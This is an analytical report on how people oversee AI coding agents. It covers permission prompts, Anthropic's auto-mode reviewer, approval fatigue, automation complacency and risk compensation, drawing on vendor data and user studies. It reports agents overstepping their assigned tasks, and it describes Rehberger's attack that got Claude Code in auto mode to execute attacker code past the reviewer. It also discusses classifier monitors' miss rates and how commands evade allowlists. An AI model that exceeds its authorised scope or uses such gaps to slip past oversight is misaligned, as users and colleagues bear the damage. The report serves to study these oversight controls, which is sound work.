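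The disclaimers follow from how the reviewers work. Cursor explains that its model is non-deterministic and can be too permissive or too strict. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning that it gives up the certainty of a fixed rule to judge an action in context. They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

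In its VS Code guide, Microsoft calls terminal auto-approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", nearly the same phrase Cursor uses for a different kind of control. Microsoft's feature compares commands with written rules, without any AI judgement. Microsoft explains that its software may not identify every part of a compound command, that it reads commands for some shells using another shell's grammar, and that a disguised command can avoid matching a rule. It advises anyone worried about prompt injection to use a sandbox or a container. A reader who knows the phrase from one product cannot tell from it why the other product's control might fail.

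### The August 2026 test and the report that followed

Two Anthropic employees made stronger claims than any in the company's announcement. In July, before Anthropic had published its evidence for the new default, Cat Wu told a conference audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, quoted her remark on 8 August, the day after the evidence appeared. He also quoted Thariq Shihipar, who wrote that Anthropic should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the ability to send data out.

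The main evidence on prompt injection was the test by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. An attempt counted as a success if, outside a test, it would have caused an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic commissioned the work but did not see the 72 scenarios beforehand. The attacks had been tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison.

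Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the testers ran each scenario ten times, and repeats of a scenario are likely to have the same result. If they always did, the test would provide only 72 independent observations, and the upper limit would rise to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

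The test also provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode itself added, since almost no attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without a reviewer. The testers used their own browser connection and left out the safeguards built into each company's browser extension. Anthropic therefore advised readers to treat the results as "a measurement of the underlying model", but it presented them under the heading "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk".

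Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. On 26 August, twelve days after the new default took effect, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he had got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code. He tried three variants five times each, and they succeeded three, three and four times. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he considered the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Five runs are enough to show that the attack was repeatable, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 95%.

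In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison highlighted this result because auto mode had allowed the process to start and then prevented Claude from ending it.

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic. By his account, the company closed the report as "Informative", meaning it did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic explained that auto mode is "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier" and "not a security guarantee". Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, also attributes to the company the points that the reviewer is not meant to catch such attacks and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network limits, but The Next Web presents those points as Rehberger's own reading.

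Anthropic did not answer The Register's request for comment, and The Next Web found no public response when it covered the story a few days later. The phrase "convenience feature" therefore comes only from Rehberger's paraphrase. However, Anthropic had already stated the underlying position in writing, saying that auto mode has a non-zero miss rate and does not guarantee safety. In its documentation, it also describes each permission mode as making "a different tradeoff between convenience and oversight", which is milder than calling auto mode a convenience.

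Rehberger thought Anthropic sent mixed messages by publishing an attack success rate of zero and then declining to treat a working attack as a defect. Crosley, a developer, defended Anthropic's reply as more honest than promising protection that no classifier could provide. But he agreed that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero rate as a property of the product.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A fixed test set estimates the average success rate of attacks prepared in advance, in this case against another model. A researcher testing a particular product looks for the attack that works best against it, and needs only one. An attack outside the test set could succeed most of the time even when the average success rate across the 72 scenarios is zero. Rehberger's attack may also have fallen outside the category under test. Willison accepted a reader's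 point that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker.

This explanation addresses a charge of false reporting more fully than it addresses Rehberger's complaint. Anthropic had published similar distinctions, warning that the miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". But the company used the test result of zero to justify a default for millions of sessions, and its explanation of what the reviewer was not meant to do reached the public through one researcher's blog. The reply is easier to reconcile with the test result than with Wu's remark that the company had mitigated nearly every attack.

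Anthropic kept tightening the feature after it closed the report. Crosley describes a release on 1 September that stopped auto mode from approving several kinds of action on its own, including some attempts to evade network limits, unless the user's configuration marks them as expected. The release also introduced the prompt before an agent's first read outside its working directories. The release notes do not cover whether either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack, and Crosley warns against assuming that it would.

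## Why people stop checking

A control without a guarantee leaves some of the checking to the user. For decades, psychologists have studied how well people check a machine that nearly always works. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy. In 2026, several researchers tested people working with agents.

### Complacency, bias and fatigue

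Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Suppose a programmer has used an automatic reviewer for months without trouble and no longer reads the list of commands her agent has run. When the reviewer wrongly allows a force push, she finds out only after a colleague's work has disappeared.

Automation bias means following an automated system's advice instead of weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a programmer sees in the morning that a colleague has added work to a branch. Later, an agent recommends a force push to repair the branch. She reads the request and agrees, giving the recommendation more weight than what she saw. Researchers call this a commission error. Automation bias also includes omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. These overlap with complacency.

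Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to approval prompts as they see more of them. In this case, the programmer approves the force push because the prompt is her sixtieth of the afternoon and the other fifty-nine were harmless. No automated system has vetted the request, so she is the only check on it.

The right remedy depends on why a user's review fails. Showing fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but if an automatic reviewer replaces them, users may become complacent about the reviewer. Neither change helps someone who reads a request carefully and is persuaded by the agent's argument for it.

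### Steady automation and competing tasks

The best-known experiment on complacency comes from an aviation study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

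For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the failures were easy enough to see. Participants missed them when other work competed for their attention and the automation was too predictable to draw it back.

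Both conditions are common in work with agents. People use an agent so that they can do something else while it works, and a reviewer with a steady error rate resembles the constant-reliability condition. Agent users may also have less to look at than the simulator's participants, who had a monitoring display, because no dialog opens when an automatic reviewer allows an action.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as novices. They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that practice alone does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. If these findings hold for agents, telling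 users in the documentation to stay alert will do little by itself.

Their model explains both problems mainly through attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the system. It also includes a feedback loop they call learned carelessness. Someone who checks less and suffers no harm takes this as a sign that checking less is safe, and then checks even less. Agents do little to break this loop, because a user gets no notice when a reviewer lets a dangerous action through and may learn of it only if the damage becomes visible.

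Checking can also turn up very little. If a dangerous call gets past the reviewer about once in 59,000 calls, as in the earlier example, a user who spends eight seconds checking each call would need about 130 hours to find one.

This arithmetic supports an objection to the idea of complacency. A person who checks rarely may be dividing limited attention sensibly, and even someone who divides it perfectly will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. The right amount of checking depends on the possible damage, so 130 hours might be reasonable for a bank's payment system but absurd for a hobby project. A user can also check selectively, looking only at deletions and pushes. The 1993 experiment partly counters the objection, because its constant condition included consistently poor automation, which gave participants good reason to keep checking.

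### Repeated warnings

Approval fatigue has a closer parallel in computer security, where researchers study habituation. People habituate when they respond less to something after seeing it repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tracked this over time. In the first, researchers recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered at least partly between days. In the second, people installed apps on their own mobile devices for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

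Unlike these fixed warnings, an agent's approval prompts change with the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that research on Android permissions covered access to protected resources, while a coding agent can ask to run commands it chooses as it works. The changing text might hold a user's attention better, but it also makes each prompt harder to judge, because the user has to work out what a new command would do.

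Reading a prompt carefully does not help if it omits the information that matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let actions run without approving each one, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. (Some reports fall into both groups.) For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. The reports cannot show how often approval fails, because they exclude unreported sessions.

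### The test with 1,053 paid testers

The largest experiment on approval prompts comes from the evidence Anthropic published in August 2026 for making auto mode the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer.

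The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

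If both the reviewer and the human tester had been able to stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer would have stopped alone, but 76 points more than the tester would have stopped alone.

The table also suggests that people and the reviewer tend to miss the same commands, perhaps because some are harder for both to recognise. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses, but they caught 6. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore overstate how much protection a second check adds.

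Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's block rate stayed flat. This pattern fits approval fatigue, but each tester received only one dangerous command, so the early and late refusal rates come from different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic did not publish the number of testers at each stage or explain how the dangerous prompt was timed.

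Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do real harm. That last possibility limits how well the result applies to people working on their own code, where a mistake could destroy something they care about. However, people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual.

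The comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the testers or the reviewer. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and a machine that blocked 89% of all commands at random would have matched the reviewer. In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls, so random blocking is not a realistic explanation for its score. But that test used different commands and an earlier version, and it had no human participants. It is therefore impossible to tell from the August figures how much a tester's score reflects their ability to recognise danger and how much it reflects a general willingness to click "approve".

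Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result and used it to support changing the default. A small choice in the experiment's design is unlikely to have produced such a large gap. But the experiment supports only the conclusion that users who treat prompts as these testers did are safer with the reviewer. There is no separate result for people who read every command.

The experiment also doesn't measure what people watch after a reviewer has taken over. A user freed from prompts might watch the agent more closely or stop watching it. All the testers were answering prompts, so the experiment concerns approval fatigue and inattention to prompts. To test for automation complacency, researchers would need to have the reviewer let a harmful action through and record whether the user notices it in the agent's output or in the changed files.

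Developers may review an agent's code more carefully than its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reviewing the code cannot make up for this, because a command can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

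In one survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about a danger may not make people more careful, or heavy users of agents may be more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve actions quickly. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. Its sample came from social media, referrals and a paid research platform, so it does not represent developers in general. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, including 251 that respondents had completed too quickly.

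### Following an agent's advice

An October 2026 trial tested deference to an agent's judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with a coding agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes the task, which took about an hour with Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory programme helped members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it.

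Along the way they faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. One, according to Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure a farm's success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent which option to favour and also told it to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

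On the four choices of method, the analysts followed the agent's leaning 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on method alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they had the results, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

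Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of whether experts still make the important decisions or defer to their agents. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no error. Accepting a competent colleague's preference does little harm when two methods are about equally good. But a force push that destroys someone's work is an error whatever the user thinks of it, so the 86% does not estimate how often users would accept a reviewer's mistakes.

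Relying on advice also differs from relying on a control. The analysts had to decide each time whether to accept or reject the advice, whereas a user who relies on a control doesn't check and may never learn that there was a decision to make. The trial is therefore closer to automation bias than to complacency, though it doesn't fully match automation bias either, because researchers usually define that bias in terms of wrong advice.

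The analysts' accounts of their own work are more relevant to safety controls. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People who do not notice an agent's influence may also misjudge how closely they supervise it. That is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which developers report how careful they are, including the one by Wu and colleagues.

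Deferring to an agent is risky when its answers can be wrong. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output closely, so they finished less of the test. Because participants chose how much to delegate, the study does not show that delegation caused the invalid solutions.

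### Fewer prompts, standing rules and planted failures

If attention runs out, asking people to approve fewer actions could make each approval more careful. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as a limited budget and finds that sending every action to a reviewer who gets tired can be less safe than sending only some. The results come from applying the model to scored actions, and no people took part.

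Suppose an agent requests 100 actions and one of the later ones is dangerous. If every action opens a prompt, a person who behaves like Anthropic's testers will refuse the dangerous one about 5% of the time. Now suppose a filter shows the person only ten of the actions, with a 90% chance of including the dangerous one. If it is included, the person sees it while still fresh and refuses it 17% of the time. The chance of stopping it is then 0.9 × 0.17, or about 15%, which is three times as high but still poor. If the filter blocked those ten actions without asking anyone, it would stop the dangerous one 90% of the time, but it would also block at least nine harmless actions.

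Yan made this kind of comparison with people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

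One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
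|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Automatic reviewer refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter. The small difference between the first two groups could be chance, and 18 prompts are probably too few to test fatigue, since the lowest refusal rate Anthropic found came after 50 or more prompts. But the result shows that a reviewer can identify every overreaching action and still leave the outcome to a weak human check. Blocking all ten referred actions would have stopped the seven overreaching ones, along with three of the eleven that the user needed.

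Standing rules did worse than individual approvals, and the difference remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant made its request. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. In 56 cases, the assistant asked to take an action that the participant had said before the session it should never take, and the participant approved it in 24 of them.

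Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted any action that the assigned tasks did not call for as overreach, and a user might welcome some of the extras. In every group, at least 84% of the participants who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight did so. Without that call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as before. No real money or data was at stake, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment, although the first 94 participants showed the same pattern.

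Participants reported a high level of control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. Those who stopped the fewest overreaching actions felt about as much in control as everyone else. A vendor that measured only users' confidence would have missed the difference in protection.

Enforced limits can reduce approval prompts without an automatic reviewer. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and that adding a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. It did not report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. But a sandbox depends less on the user's attention, since it restricts the commands inside it whether or not anyone is watching. Developers seem to value such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable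 or reversible.

Another remedy is to let people see the automation fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, although some complacency remained. The equivalent for an agent would be an occasional harmless prompt made to look dangerous, followed by feedback if the user approved it. Anthropic's swapped prompt had this form, but the company used it to measure attention and did not test it as training. Such drills would also add interruptions, and a user who had seen several might mistake a real dangerous command for another drill.

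## What users do with these features

Usage records show what people let an agent do, but not what they believe about the controls around it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that a system "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do the work.

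Users can rely on a safety feature without trusting it, or trust it without using it. A programmer who doubts an automatic reviewer may leave it on because it is the default or because a deadline is close. Another may trust a sandbox but never turn it on because the setup takes too long. A user's choice of mode is therefore direct evidence of reliance but only weak evidence of trust.

Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust". They use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences between systems, and "specificity" for how closely it follows differences between the functions of one system. Someone who feels equally safe with an allowlist, an automatic reviewer and a virtual machine has low-resolution trust. In March, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of overstepping actions and 5.7% of data leaks, so someone who trusts it as much to interpret "clean up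 the PR" as to stop a leak has trust that lacks specificity.

Reliance is excessive when people skip checks that would be worth making. A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

chance that a dangerous call got past the reviewer × chance that the user would recognise it × damage prevented > cost of the check

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one call in 59,000 is a dangerous one the reviewer has missed. Checking a call for eight seconds costs about 20 cents if the programmer earns $90 an hour. A programmer who recognised every dangerous command would save money by checking every call only if the average miss caused more than about $12,000 of damage. The testers in Anthropic's August experiment refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed. At that rate, the threshold would be about $230,000.

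To show that users rely too much on a safety control, a researcher needs to know what the control misses, what the users could have caught, and how much damage was possible. Vendors' usage statistics provide little of this information because they mostly record how often people click.

### Approvals, standing rules and bypass mode

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, and they count different things.

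| Behaviour in Claude Code | Figure | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a permission prompt, published March 2026 | 93% | Prompts |
| Approving a permission prompt, published August 2026 | 97% | Prompts |
| Rejecting a plan that Claude presents for approval | 39% | Plans |
| Having written an allow rule for shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Having used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
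| Starting in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% between the two announcements. Users may have grown more careless, or agents may have made fewer objectionable requests. The mix of users may also have changed, because auto mode came out in between and drew some people away from prompts. An approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, and it gives more weight to users who answer more of them.

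The 62% figure combines actions such as clicking "don't ask again" for a test command, which gives an agent little new power, with using bypass mode, which removes nearly every check. The figure for sessions that start in bypass mode is clearer. In a quarter of sessions, the user began with neither prompts nor a reviewer.

The allow rules are often broader than they look. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which permit nearly as much. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, about 48% of that group had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run code. If they cover only users who have written a rule, the figure for all active users is about 24%. Anthropic adds that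 the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues detected "a sizable minority" of users who let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which the agent could use to start a second copy of Codex without restrictions. People at an AI company presumably know what Python can do, so convenience explains these rules better than ignorance does.

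Even a cautious user can write a rule that permits too much. In the Cursor forum post *Serious permissions model for auto-run commands*, a user wanted to let the agent run a test suite without asking. The agent had learned to type `cd tofu && tofu apply -auto-approve`, which changes the user's infrastructure without confirmation. According to the post, a rule allowing `cd`, a harmless command for changing folders, would have let the whole line run. The user noticed the problem in time and complained that Cursor was promoting the allowlist without explaining how it worked.

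People also delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The study appeared a month before auto mode, so these users were not delegating approvals to auto mode's reviewer.

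The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a less favourable view of the same data, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

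Interruptions may not make up for the missing approvals. Anthropic sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. Users also have little chance to interrupt a fast action, such as a deletion that finishes in a second, though they can interrupt an agent that drifts over several minutes.

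The comparison also doesn't follow typical people over time. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic suggests they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic was more cautious about this style of supervision in its later account of how it contains Claude. It called the approach fallible because users need enough technical knowledge and attention to notice an agent going off course, and expected it to work much less well when people run several agents at once.

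### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively". This inference is weak because, if one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. An average across millions of prompts won't reveal a difference that small.

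If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, users who refuse 3% of requests refuse 300 for every dangerous one they receive. Nearly all their refusals must then have other causes, such as a change of mind or a dislike of the agent's approach. The true share of dangerous requests is unknown, but other data suggest it is small. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls through its API, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Many irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are what the user wanted.

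Automatic reviewers have high approval rates too. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, though a high rate was to be expected because users had already approved those requests. It also caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping, so a reviewer can approve almost everything in ordinary use and still stop most of the dangerous actions in a test.

The approval rate doesn't measure how well users catch dangerous requests. Suppose two users each answer 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and each approves 97%. The first refuses nine dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones, which stops 90% of the dangerous requests. The second refuses 30 requests at random, which stops 3% of the dangerous ones on average.

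The same users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently do push back on some requests, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a permission prompt does. It sets out a whole approach, and a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern decisions about how to do it. Users who read plans and prompts with equal care could still reject far more plans.

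Better evidence would compare how often users refuse dangerous and harmless requests in their own projects. Vendors could start with their existing records by running an automatic reviewer over requests that users approved by hand, asking people to grade the ones it would have blocked, and counting how many were really dangerous. Response times would also help. Approving a command before anyone could have read it is careless even if the command was safe, and a user who takes no longer over an unfamiliar deletion than over a routine test is probably not reading either.

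The refusal rate for dangerous commands in the August experiment was 13.6%. Even though the setting was artificial, this is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

### Risk compensation

If users check badly, a reviewer that checks better should reduce harm, unless users respond by taking more risks. Risk compensation is the idea that people who feel better protected are less cautious, which offsets some of the protection.

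In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that safety measures lead people to take more risks. From the 1960s, American rules required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety equipment. Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that actual deaths were no lower than predicted. His figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. He concluded that drivers had offset the added safety by driving more dangerously.

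Leon Robertson argued in 1977 that Peltzman had not properly separated the vehicles that the rules covered from those they did not, such as motorcycles. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that Peltzman's result depended on statistical choices, and that reasonable alternatives implied the rules had saved many lives. In a 2003 study of seat-belt laws in American states, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign of the extra danger to other people that Peltzman's theory predicts. This later work doesn't rule out some compensation, but it is evidence against the claim that drivers cancel the whole benefit.

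Software offers a closer analogy. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein tested how a feeling of control affects what people disclose. In one experiment, they asked students to fill in profiles for a new university networking site. They told some students that the site would publish their profile, and others that it would publish a randomly chosen half of the profiles. The second group faced a lower risk of exposure but had less control over it, and they answered fewer of the sensitive questions. In another experiment, people disclosed more when they had explicit control over publication, even though they could not control how strangers might later use the information.

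The privacy study measured disclosure and Peltzman studied driving, so neither shows how people behave with agents. Together they suggest that users may respond more to how much control they feel they have than to the risk they face, and that some of the harm may fall on other people. A force push can destroy a colleague's work, much as a fast driver endangers pedestrians.

### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

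The effect on agents depends on three quantities:

expected harm = dangerous actions attempted × miss rate × average damage

In the tester experiment, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the reviewer missed 11.0%. If the number of attempts and the average damage stayed the same, the reviewer would cut expected harm by 87%. That benefit would disappear if the agent attempted about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands (86.4 ÷ 11.0), or 3.9 times as many if users also trusted it with work in which the average mistake did twice as much damage.

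The result depends heavily on who did the checking before. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and for the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported in March on real cases of overstepping. The last two starting points are hypothetical. The 17% column is only a rough guide because that rate comes from different actions.

| Who checked before | Share missed | Break-even rise in attempts, reviewer misses 11% | Break-even rise, reviewer misses 17% |
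|---|---|---|---|
| No one (bypass mode) | 100% | 9.1 times | 5.9 times |
| A person like the average tester | 86.4% | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| A person who misses half | 50% | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| A careful expert | 5% | 0.45 times | 0.29 times |

Relying on the reviewer would increase expected harm for a careful expert even if nothing else changed. Expected harm would be 2.2 times as high if the reviewer missed 11% of dangerous attempts and 3.4 times as high if it missed 17%. To keep expected harm the same, the expert would have to cut dangerous attempts by more than half. In this calculation, the reviewer reduces expected harm only for people who miss a larger share of dangerous attempts than it does.

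Exposure seems to rise with auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published with the new default, Vorwerck (2026) says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Nine is more than 7.8, but the two numbers are not comparable, because an agent that makes the same hundred requests with fewer pauses has not attempted anything more dangerous. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts rose by 25% too, people who check as the testers did would still cut their expected harm by 84%.

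Some users expand their work much further. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually keeps three or four sessions running in parallel. He described one agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and said that only auto mode made such work possible. If a programmer goes from one eight-hour session a day to four, plus a seven-hour overnight run, agent time rises from 8 hours to 39, a factor of 4.9. If dangerous attempts rise in proportion, expected harm falls by 38% with a reviewer that misses 11% of them, but only about 4% with one that misses 17%.

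The programmer would also get far more done, so harm per finished task could fall even if total harm stayed the same. This is good for the programmer, but less obviously good for customers or colleagues, who share the harm and may not benefit from the extra work.

The formula also leaves out that a person who answers prompts sees what the agent is doing and may stop it for other reasons. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told Vorwerck that employees no longer have to monitor their agents "for hours on end". If employees used to catch some mistakes while monitoring, comparing miss rates at the prompt overstates the benefit of replacing the prompt.

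Vorwerck's interviews also contain evidence against risk compensation. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Zhou does the same when Claude reviews other people's code for him, and Nuro's engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands. These people rely on the agent less when the stakes are higher, as Lee and See would recommend. But Anthropic chose the customers, and engineers willing to discuss their safeguards in public may be more careful than most.

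### The comparison of flagged sessions

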